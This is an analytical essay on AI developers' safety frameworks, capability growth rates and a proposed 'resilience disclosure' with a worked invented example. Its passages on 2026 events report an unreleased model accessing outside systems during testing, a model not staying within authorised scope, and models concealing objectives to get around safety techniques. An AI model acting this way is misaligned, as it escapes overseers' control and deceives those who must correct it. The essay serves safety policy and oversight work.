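In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They think AGI could plausibly exist by 2030, so they concentrate on "anytime" safeguards, which a company could quickly add to the kind of model it already builds.

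They also state the assumptions behind the plan, including approximate continuity, which is the assumption that general capability rises fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. It does not limit how fast capability can rise in calendar time. If AI systems took over research and multiplied the total effort by ten, capability could jump within weeks and the assumption would still hold, because research effort would have jumped too.

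Continuity lets the company prepare for the next few sizes of model and correct its mistakes along the way. For example, it can strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments where it tests models, before a model can break out of them. Without continuity, it would have to be ready at any moment for a system of any ability, which Shah and colleagues consider impractical.

If research accelerates sharply, safety work has to accelerate with it. Shah and colleagues expect AI to do most of that work eventually. They argue that a jump in calendar time would then look closer to the trend when measured against the amount of thinking that went into preparing for it. But some of the work may not speed up. Suppose a new model arrives every 180 days and its safeguards also take 180 days, with 150 for engineering and testing and 30 for human decisions and outside review. If AI makes research and engineering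 ten times faster, the next model arrives after 18 days, but its safeguards take 45 days (15 + 30) and are 27 days late. This happens even though capability has stayed continuous with respect to inputs. The developer would have to hold the model back or cut the human decisions and review.

Shah and colleagues' plan can accept sudden improvements within limits. A model should not go from very poor at a task to reliable at it in one step, surprises should be rare enough to deal with using reasonable effort, and a jump should affect one narrow skill instead of everything at once. These limits are reasonable, but they are stated in words instead of numbers, so two people could disagree about whether a particular jump had crossed one.

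The first limit also looks too lenient for some dangers. Shah and colleagues argue that the worst harms require complex plans, which an unreliable model would fail to carry out. This is persuasive for an attack that allows only one attempt. But if an attacker can fail repeatedly with little consequence, as may be true of some cyberattacks, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A rise in the success rate from zero to 10% could then matter more than a later rise from 50% to 90%.

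### How good is the evidence for continuity?

Shah and colleagues cite Katja Grace's historical search, which found only a few large discontinuities in technology, and add evidence from AI. Researchers have used smaller models to predict larger models' average scores on broad collections of tests fairly well. In one study, extrapolating over a tenfold increase in computing power gave errors of up to 20 percentage points. Predictions that accurate can rule out a leap to superhuman ability, but a safety framework needs more precise ones. If a threshold is a test score of 60% and the developer expects its next model to score 50%, a 20-point error could put the model well past the threshold.

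Shah and colleagues report that the computing power used for training has grown about fourfold a year, which would produce the tenfold increase in 20 months. They also report that better algorithms double the effective computing power every eight months. Together, these give yearly growth of 4 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 11-fold, so the tenfold increase takes about eleven months.

Individual skills are harder to predict than average performance. Researchers call it "emergence" when a skill is absent in small models and appears in large ones. Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90% correct, and found only a few. One was GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems, where the improvement took more than ten times the training computation.

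Some emergence is an effect of the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each part right 70% of the time scores 3%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The score jumps even though the underlying skill improves gradually. Shah and colleagues concede that this is less comforting than it sounds, because people usually care whether the whole answer works, and researchers may find a measure that rises smoothly only after seeing the jump.

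They also admit that progress can come from outside the company. If users found a new way of prompting or equipping a model that greatly increased its abilities, everybody would have those abilities at once, even though the model had passed its safety tests without them. If an entirely new kind of AI replaced today's, they would need to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. This is an honest account of what happens if the assumption is wrong, but it leaves the new plan for later, when there may be little time to write one.

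### OpenAI's continuous world

In March 2025, OpenAI announced a similar change of mind in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company says it used to regard AGI as a single moment when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, and that it now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

If AI progress is continuous, iterative deployment makes sense because a company learns how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one, watching how people use it and giving society time to adapt. If progress is discontinuous, a company learns little from weak systems and should treat every system with more caution than its abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI cites its 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of this older policy.

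*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who had led policy work at OpenAI, disputed OpenAI's account of GPT-2. The dispute matters because the GPT-2 story serves as evidence for how cautious the company should be. It supports the new policy if the caution of 2019 was a mistake based on a wrong picture of progress, but if that caution was reasonable given what the company knew then, it supports caution whenever the company is unsure.

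The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, found the message about pace confusing, and its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* asks what "continuous" is supposed to mean. The objection is fair, because OpenAI's post also says that the company expects the transformative effects of AGI to begin within a few years, and that the world afterwards may differ from today's by more than today's differs from the 1500s. A reader who took "continuous" to mean "gradual" would have misunderstood the company badly. Shah and colleagues avoid this confusion by saying what progress is continuous with respect to.

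OpenAI says it is open to being wrong about how progress will unfold. It says the risks of some future model may outweigh the benefits, in which case it would probably test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release the AI's outputs instead of the AI itself. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it had made a looser promise to change its deployment plans significantly if the balance of risks shifted. In neither text does OpenAI give a growth rate or say what observation would show that its view of progress as continuous had failed.

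The company relies heavily on layers of protection. It trains models to refuse harmful requests, monitors their use and protects its systems, so that an accident would happen only if every layer failed. If each of three layers lets through 20% of attacks and they fail independently, only 0.2³ = 0.8% get through all three. But a sudden gain in the models' ability might weaken all the layers together, and then more than 0.8% would get through. The blogger thezvi makes a related objection in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, that there can be important phase changes between models, after which old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat.

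OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous abilities into levels that include "high" and "critical". In December 2025, the company said it was planning as though new models could reach the "high" level (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*). This may be the most robust part of any of its statements because, like starting on safeguards before the first doubling, it requires no forecast. Planning this way is harder at the "critical" level, where the safeguards cost more and may not exist yet.

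### Anthropic's promises and goals

In March 2023, Anthropic published an essay that was closer to scenario analysis than any of these documents. It described an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic case for how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic case, existing methods would largely be enough. In the pessimistic case, the problem could not be solved, and the company thought its job would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm. These narratives describe what the company would do in each case, which resilience disclosures by oil companies often omitted, but they don't include a timetable or the pace of growth.

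Its safety framework takes another approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable. This rule doesn't depend on any assumption about growth. If such capabilities arrived early, Anthropic would have to wait for the safeguards, whatever the cost.

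Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect in February and changed this. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment and safeguards, and on Risk Reports, which assess the current danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the goals are not hard commitments, although Anthropic says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company. Anthropic does commit to pursuing the relevant Roadmap goals if its AI becomes able to automate research and development.

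Anthropic publishes the Risk Reports every three to six months, which involves an implicit assumption about growth. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow between reports at the doubling times forecasters have discussed.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| 4 months | 1.7× | 2.8× |
| 89 days | 2.0× | 4.1× |

On the slowest trend, models differ little from one report to the next. On the fastest, the models described in a six-month-old report have a quarter of the time horizon of current ones. Anthropic also publishes system cards with its new models, and readers can combine these with the reports to fill part of the gap between reports.

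A company can be more ambitious in its goals than in its promises, because missing a goal does not mean breaking its word. By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had met two of its Roadmap goals by launching the ambitious security research projects it had planned and finishing an internal report on data retention. These are small tests of the Roadmap, since launching a project does not in itself make a model's weights hard to steal. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way. Later in April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

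In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the change broke commitments many people had relied on when making important decisions, and identifies flexibility as the new policy's main design principle. Flexibility can help a company respond to an unexpected future, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to predict what the company will do. A resilience disclosure is meant to help them predict that.

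METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' frameworks, including those of Meta and xAI. In its 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. xAI's 2025 framework used numbers, including a limit on how often a model might lie in a particular test. But that limit applies to a finished model's behavior and doesn't show when xAI expects a more dangerous model or whether its safeguards would be ready.

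### What the rules ask about the future

The most forward-looking rule is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which developers of the most capable models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter define risk tiers, which work like capability thresholds, and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

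This comes close to calling for a growth path. But the result is still a forecast, and a developer could comply by giving one well-argued range of dates without saying what would happen if the model arrived before that range. The Code also calls for risk scenarios, but these describe how a model might cause harm, such as the steps someone might take to attack a power grid with it. The scenarios could cover every kind of harm and still all assume the same speed of progress.

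Under the Code, developers estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. They may express these estimates as scores such as "moderate" or "critical", as a matrix of likelihood and impact, or as quantities. Investors assessing climate risk found that similar freedom in climate reporting made companies hard to compare. The main reader of an AI developer's framework is the European Commission's AI Office, which receives it in full and can ask questions about it. The public may see only a summary.

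California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, what safeguards they apply and when they update the framework. They must also give the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but they don't have to forecast when a model will reach the next threshold. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, so a developer that volunteered a growth scenario would have some protection if the scenario proved wrong. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows SB 53.

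A developer that operates in several jurisdictions can try to satisfy their rules with one document. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices match the Californian law and the European Code. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and goes beyond current legal requirements. The new document covers released models and, in some cases, internal use, for the risk that a model might get around human oversight.

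Coverage of internal use may matter most if growth is fast. If AI systems do the research that produces their successors, the most capable model will often be one that no customer has used. A rule that applies only at release would miss the period in which that model does its work. In September, Lehane (2026) argued on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national requirements that depend on a model's capability (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Congress could write such rules to apply as soon as a developer has a capable model.

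### Plans against events in 2026

OpenAI's safety plans faced a difficult test in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems, and began rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, says the run stayed paused until 28 August.

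OpenAI said in 2025 that it would learn about safety by releasing models and would test especially risky ones in secure, controlled settings. The controlled setting failed before release. Pausing was the right sort of response, and it fits the general promise to mitigate risks before they materialise. But readers of the 2025 post could not have worked out how serious an event would stop training, for how long, or what would allow it to restart. OpenAI also moved quickly between risk levels, from planning for "high" models to rewriting its rules for "critical" ones in a little over eight months.

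OpenAI's next decision followed its plan more closely. In late September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had said that it might encounter a model with unacceptable risks, and when it did, it withheld the model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports that by the end of November, a measure of the company's annualised revenue was nearly 20% below what it had expected. People familiar with the matter mostly blamed the weak reception of a later model, GPT-6.2, so the shortfall is poor evidence of how much revenue OpenAI lost by shelving Astra. It does show how much commercial pressure the company would be under when it next had to decide whether to withhold a model.

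Anthropic changed its plan before an event could test it. Under its 2025 policy, the company would stop if capability outran safeguards. By the time evidence of faster growth strengthened in late 2026, that commitment had become conditional on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, devotes an appendix to commitments related to competitors.

If the company would keep going whenever its rivals did, the new policy is more honest, and the old promise would have misled people. But that promise may also have given staff the standing to say no. Either way, the old policy was less resilient than it looked because it depended on a competitor's behaviour, which no capability evaluation measures. The 2025 policy would have passed an assessment that tested it only against different speeds of growth.

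The frameworks also change often. Anthropic's went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months. The company logs the changes, so readers can check what it had promised on a given date, but somebody who read the policy in February and relied on it in August would have been using an outdated version.

### What Anthropic told investors

Climate reporting grew out of what companies tell investors, and in October 2026 securities law required Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to tell investors about its risks. The company made its S-1, the American filing that precedes a first sale of shares, public on 26 October. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the filing of Anthropic's rival SpaceX.

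Anthropic warns that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Because AI now contributes to its research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that models could pass on flaws to their successors that the company would find hard to detect. Anthropic also warns, in a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, that it may discover some abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense.

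Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's admission that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. Much of the evidence for a safety plan comes from such measurements. Developers increasingly present this evidence as a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If these measurements become less reliable as models become more capable, the safety case weakens when people most need it.

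Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case for misuse. The developer can argue that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, or that the safeguards withstood determined attacks by its own testers, who get extra advantages such as full knowledge of the defences. The first argument fails once a model becomes capable enough, which happens sooner if capabilities grow faster, and the developer needs the second ready by then. Anthropic has in effect warned investors that it might not have the second ready in time.

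The filing's risk factors are still a long way from a resilience disclosure. None of the warnings that reporters quoted gives a growth rate, a date, or an account of what the company would do. The TCFD complained of the same gap in companies that published risks without a strategy. Lawyers have a reason to leave out the detail. The American safe harbor for forward-looking statements does not cover initial public offerings, so a long list of things that could go wrong protects the company, while a detailed scenario gives a disappointed shareholder something to quote in a lawsuit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been more specific outside the filing. He warned in September that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet, and he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Readers of the filing would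 need to combine these statements with the risk factors themselves.

The filing discloses more about what drives the growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the core of the business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. He also finds that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, the company will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic is therefore asking investors to fund a process that it also lists as a danger. These positions are compatible, since many companies profit from risky activities, but they mean the fast-growth scenario is closer to Anthropic's strategy than to a remote stress test.

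Anthropic could afford to hold a model back for six months even if it earned nothing in that time. The New Republic reports that the company has agreed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is about $24 billion for six months, although the payments may well rise over time. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and has since raised $81 billion from its listing. It is harder to predict what its competitors would do in those six months and how its new shareholders would react, and neither can be worked out from its cash balance.

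Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to pay for a catastrophic AI accident. Much of the loss would then fall on people who own no shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues for a second prospectus about the risks to everybody else. Climate reporting had the same problem, because a company had to disclose what might hurt its profits but could say much less about the harm its products did. The gap is wider for an AI developer, because an accident that the company survives could still be a disaster for others.

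OpenAI has not yet had to publish a comparable list. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company filed confidentially in June 2026. In early December, OpenAI still hoped to list its shares in 2027.

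## What could an AI developer's resilience disclosure contain?

Anthropic's filing lists dangers without giving a growth rate, and the European Code of Practice calls for the date a model is expected but not for an account of what happens if it arrives sooner. A resilience disclosure would have to combine dangers and timing. The developer would name several speeds at which capability might grow and explain how its safety plan would fare at each. People have proposed most parts of such a disclosure separately.

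### Proposals so far

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, asked in *What's the short timeline plan?* how an AI company should act if it expected AI to replace its top researchers by 2027. He wanted companies to publish detailed plans, leaving out any secrets, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise and improve them. In his year-by-year story, AI handles eight-hour engineering tasks in 2026, replaces a top researcher in 2027 and does the work of 10,000 to a million researchers in 2028.

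Hobbhahn's post, which he called low-effort, works much like a stress test. He assumed that safety research would produce no major breakthrough, that governments would change little, and that the company would accept a delay of at most three months. Under those conditions, his minimum aims were that nobody could steal the model's weights and that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research would not be secretly working against its developers. He admitted his plan was inconsistent, since a company that refuses a longer pause might also refuse to make sacrifices for models whose reasoning people can read. He thought a better plan would state how much risk the company expects, what it will spend on safety and which risks it would accept.

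*What's the short timeline plan?* tests its plan against only one future, though. One reply pointed out that the post assumes governments will not react in time, and that a plan relying on governments would look very different. A plan that works only if governments don't intervene is fragile in the same way as one that works at only one doubling time.

Other proposals concern crises. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that a company give selected agencies a safety case before it uses a powerful model internally, and that it write a "disaster resilience plan" with governments and outside experts. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a hypothetical single national project with its own scenario-planning division. Its crisis plans would be as detailed as the American plan for nuclear war, and would cover insiders trying to seize power and a foreign state stealing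 the model weights. Plans like these explain what to do after something goes wrong, but they would be much the same for a slow project as for a fast one.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) comes closer to addressing speed. It models how far tests underestimate a model's abilities and how long testers take to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. In one of its scenarios for governments, new capabilities appear safe, but testers have done little work and minor concerns are coming in. According to the paper, the tests probably understate the risk in this case, and it recommends investing heavily in testing.

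*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to a full stress test. It considers a regulator that might promise both to cap the monthly risk that humans irreversibly lose control of AI and to limit how far safety work may delay development. In Gan's scenario, the final model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times, which would take at least 17.2 months even if the lab devoted all its computing power to it. The lab has at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. No policy can therefore keep both promises if safety research is less than 17.2 ÷ 30 = 57% as productive as Gan assumed.

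This is a reverse stress test of a policy, and as with other such tests, readers can compare the 57% with their own beliefs. Gan took his inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments because nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety, so the method is more useful than the figure.

### An invented plan and its formula

The developer, plan and stories in the following illustration are imaginary. Only the two doubling times have a basis in measurement, since they are close to the slowest and fastest trends that METR has reported.

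Suppose the developer is worried about hacking. It measures a model's time horizon on a private set of hacking tasks, and its safety framework sets a capability threshold at 40 hours. Because the safeguards take 180 days to build, the framework also sets an early-warning level at 10 hours. The developer tests its best model every 90 days and starts building the safeguards if the result is 10 hours or more. Any model past the threshold stays out of use until the safeguards are ready.

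Four numbers describe this plan:

- b, the buffer, is the threshold divided by the early-warning level, so 40 ÷ 10 = 4;
- d is the doubling time in days;
- E is the number of days between evaluations, here 90;
- S is the number of days the developer needs to build the safeguards, here 180.

To get from the warning level to the threshold, the model's horizon must double log₂(b) times. With a buffer of 4 that is twice, which takes 2d days. In the worst case the model passes the warning level just after a test, and the developer loses E days before the next one. The remaining time has to be long enough to build the safeguards, so the plan holds if

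d × log₂(b) − E ≥ S.

### Three stories

The slow story explains why growth might keep to its older pace:

> It takes years to connect new data centres to the power grid. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, but researchers still wait for chips to run experiments, so the extra code helps less than people hoped. Several developers remain close in capability, and none gains much by rushing. Regulators have time to hire people who understand the tests.

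The fast story takes the same companies through automated research:

> AI systems take over the programming and then much of the choice of experiments. Each model helps to train the next one. Progress is fastest on work that a computer can grade, such as finding software flaws. The safety team uses the same AI systems but still waits for outside reviewers. Two rivals release stronger models within a month, and the sales staff ask why their company is holding back.

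In the sudden story, the trend gives no warning:

> Growth is ordinary for a year. Then a small team finds a way to train existing models on much longer tasks. The method needs no new data centre. Within weeks the best model's hacking ability has quadrupled, while its ability in chemistry has barely improved. A member of the team leaves for a competitor.

| | Slow | Fast | Sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
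| Doubling time | 207 days | 89 days | 207 days, plus one fourfold jump |
| Time from warning level to threshold | 414 days | 178 days | None |
| Notice after a 90-day wait for the next test | 324 days | 88 days | None |
| Safeguards ready | 144 days early | 92 days late | Up to 270 days late |

The plan passes only in the slow scenario. In the sudden scenario, a model can be just under the warning level at one test and at the threshold by the next. A jump of four times or more between tests can therefore happen without warning, whatever the doubling time.

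Much smaller jumps would also break the plan. A jump by a factor of J reduces the buffer from b to b ÷ J. On the slow trend, a doubling leaves 207 − 90 = 117 days, too few for the safeguards. At that pace, the plan can absorb a jump of at most about 1.6 times.

The developer can also calculate the doubling time below which the plan would fail. Solving 2d − 90 = 180 gives a break-even doubling time of 135 days. METR has two estimates for the period since 2023, 165 days with its old tasks and 131 with its new ones. The plan would hold with 60 days to spare on the first and fail by 8 days on the second. A developer with only a general trend couldn't honestly tell readers that this plan is resilient. It would need a trend for hacking in particular.

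### Resistance, recovery and robustness

Resistance depends on how strong a model the safeguards can withstand. Suppose the developer builds them for a model with a horizon of 80 hours, twice the threshold. In the slow story they are ready 144 days before the model reaches the threshold and last 207 days after it, which leaves plenty of time to build the next set. In the fast story the model's horizon goes from 40 hours to 80 in 89 days, but the safeguards are ready only after 92 days, three days too late.

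Withholding the model from customers would not solve this if the company kept training stronger ones. The plan would also need a rule for stopping training, which is a much more demanding commitment. A reader probably would not infer the need for such a rule from a framework that only requires safeguards to be in place before release.

Recovery matters even if the plan passes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that powerful, widely used AI should be expected to cause some incidents even with safeguards in place. The invented developer could repair a broken filter but could not retrieve stolen weights in any of the three stories, and it should disclose this.

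The rule against using a model that has passed the threshold also helps the developer recover, because it gives the developer time to finish late safeguards. In the slow story, the rule would cause no delay. In the fast story, it would keep the model out of use for up to 92 days, about the three months that Hobbhahn thought a company might accept. In the sudden story, it would keep the model out of use for 180 days from the test, about twice as long, and staff might already have used the model for up to 90 days without knowing what it could do.

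The original schedule works in one of the three stories. With the rule, it also works in the fast story, provided the company actually stops. Even with the rule, it fails in the sudden story if anything went wrong before the test.

### Repairing the plan

A disclosure should also include what the developer would change, which many climate reports left out. The table shows how early or late the safeguards would be after four possible changes. The "sudden" column shows the worst case.

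| Change to the plan | Slow | Fast | Sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144 days early | 92 days late | 270 days late |
| Test every day | 233 days early | 3 days late | 181 days late |
| Build half the safeguards now | 234 days early | 2 days late | 180 days late |
| Lower the warning level to 4.9 hours | 358 days early | Just in time | 56 days late |
| Test every 30 days and build half the safeguards now | 294 days early | 58 days early | 120 days late |

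Testing more often isn't enough by itself, because in the fast story the model takes 178 days to get from the warning level to the threshold and the safeguards take 180. Lowering the warning level works only if the buffer rises from 4 to about 8.2, and if growth is then slow, the developer will finish its safeguards nearly a year early. The combination in the last row seems the best choice because it leaves some room for error in the fast story.

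*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that safety and security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is far worse than building testing facilities too early. This argument is strong for tests, which are cheap, but weaker for safeguards that a developer has to build before it knows exactly what they must stop, since some of that work may be wasted.

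None of the changes makes the plan work in the sudden story, so there the developer has to rely on testing each new model before anyone uses it and on people who are willing to stop.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. If AI speeds up research, the second doubling could be shorter than the first. Suppose it took 76% as long, the ratio implied by the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite for software after full automation. The two doublings would then take 1.76d days, and the break-even length of the first doubling would rise from 135 days to about 153. Software quality and hacking ability are different measures, so this example shows only the direction of the change.

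The plan also relies on the test being accurate. If testers draw out only half of what the model can do, a measured 10 hours is really 20, and the true buffer is 2 instead of 4. This shrinks the buffer as much as a sudden doubling would, and the plan fails even on the slow trend. The developer might find this out only when users discover a better way of prompting the model.

The 180-day figure may be the least reliable input. If the safeguards need 360 days, the plan also fails in the slow story, which gives only 324 days of notice. The formula also has no term for whether the finished safeguards work. Gan argues that extra time is valuable only if researchers can turn it into protection.

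The stories have to cover what the four numbers leave out, such as the pressure from rivals in the fast story. In the sudden story, a researcher takes the new method to a competitor. The first company could not then contain the danger by acting on its own model, so its plan also needs to include telling someone. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes rules under which developers notify regulators when a model approaches a dangerous threshold, which gives the authorities time to prepare. A developer working only from the four numbers would have no reason to include notification in its plan.

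Because the sudden jump leaves chemistry almost alone, the developer would also need separate figures for each dangerous capability.

### Signposts and triggers

Readers also need to know how the developer would recognise which story it was in. Chan and colleagues suggest indicators that could show an intelligence explosion beginning, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. They note that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or do not specify which indicators to report. The invented developer might commit to these:

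| Signpost | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time on the hacking tasks | Under 150 days over the last three tests | Build all the safeguards at once |
| New model's result compared with the company's prediction | More than 1.6 times higher | Stop internal use and tell the regulator |
| Share of research that AI leads | Up 10 percentage points since the last test | Test every 30 days |
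| Estimated time to build the safeguards | Up by 30 days | Publish a new break-even, which would be 150 days |

The first signpost is the most obvious, but it could be too slow by itself. Three tests at 90-day intervals span 180 days, and the model would reach the threshold in 178 days if growth sped up just as the model passed the warning level. The share of research that AI leads might rise earlier, although companies measure it in different ways and it is less informative about hacking.

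The second trigger is meant to catch jumps. Its value of 1.6 is the largest jump the plan can absorb on the slow trend. The developer would have to record a prediction with someone outside the company before each test, because otherwise it could always claim afterwards that the result was no surprise.

### How far the climate method carries over

An AI developer decides when to train its next model and how much of the work to give to AI, whereas an oil company does not set the carbon price. The developer could report that it can handle one pace of development and then exceed it. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September, while METR was partway through a review that found Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier.

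A developer can deal with this by committing to a speed instead of assuming one. The invented company knows that its plan fails if capability doubles faster than every 135 days, so it could promise to stay slower than that until the safeguards are ready. Laws could set similar limits for all developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a stronger model may help improve later ones. He also wants authorities to be able to block training when capabilities pass certain limits and safeguards have not kept up.

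Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily, and it has put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. Six weeks is less than half of the 92-day shortfall in the fast story. A company that slows down alone can also fall behind its rivals. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause in training hurt its competitive position, and that it wants common standards so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage. A disclosure should therefore commit to a pace for the company itself and use scenarios for the pace of its rivals.

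Climate reporters could also use scenarios from the International Energy Agency or the central banks' network, while AI has no official equivalent. METR's trends are the closest, but METR is a small non-profit and its tasks no longer measure the best models well. A published breaking point reduces the problem, because readers can compare 135 days with any estimate they trust. However, two developers with different private tests would still have breaking points on different scales.

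California might be able to supply a common format. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the state's SB 53, lists the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the choices California makes in implementing the law. The state could require a break-even for each dangerous capability as part of that detail, and other states could follow, since SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. An official scenario would still need checking, because the central banks' scenarios included an estimate that was later retracted.

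Annual reports suit climate disclosure but would be far too slow for AI. A model's horizon grows by a factor of 3.4 in a year on the slow trend and 17 on the fast one. The developer could update its disclosure whenever measured ability doubles, or after six months if that comes first. Outside review would struggle to keep up with that schedule. METR's review of Anthropic drew on about 11 weeks of internal data, during which a horizon on the fast trend would grow by a factor of 1.8. It would be sensible to publish the basic figures quickly and let the reviewers correct them later.

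The biggest difference from TCFD reporting is who gets hurt. The TCFD asked companies for information that mattered to investors, who can sell their shares, but the public has no similar way to escape an AI accident. Paul Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Shareholders' interests can also conflict with safety. Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before its November listing that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

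The definition of failure can account for this. In the worked example, the plan fails if a dangerous model exists without its safeguards, whether or not this harms the company. The main reader would be a regulator with the power to act, and the public would see most of the document.

Disclosure could help even people who want to ban some AI, because a developer's own account of when its plan would fail is better evidence for a ban than a critic's guess. The American congressman Greg Casar, for example, wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

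A company's lawyers would probably dislike the sentence "our plan fails if capability doubles faster than every 135 days", since after an accident it would prove that the company knew of the risk. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Amodei says he wants firms to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. That liability would make voluntary disclosure riskier. If the law required every developer to publish its break-even, a company would gain nothing by staying silent. The law could also protect companies whose honest forecasts proved wrong, but not those that ignored their own triggers.

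Cheap talk is harder to deal with. The person who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety framework concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the earlier version easily gave the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. thezvi complains that under the new version the company promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. He also notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, and fears that companies will write one document for the law and use another in practice.

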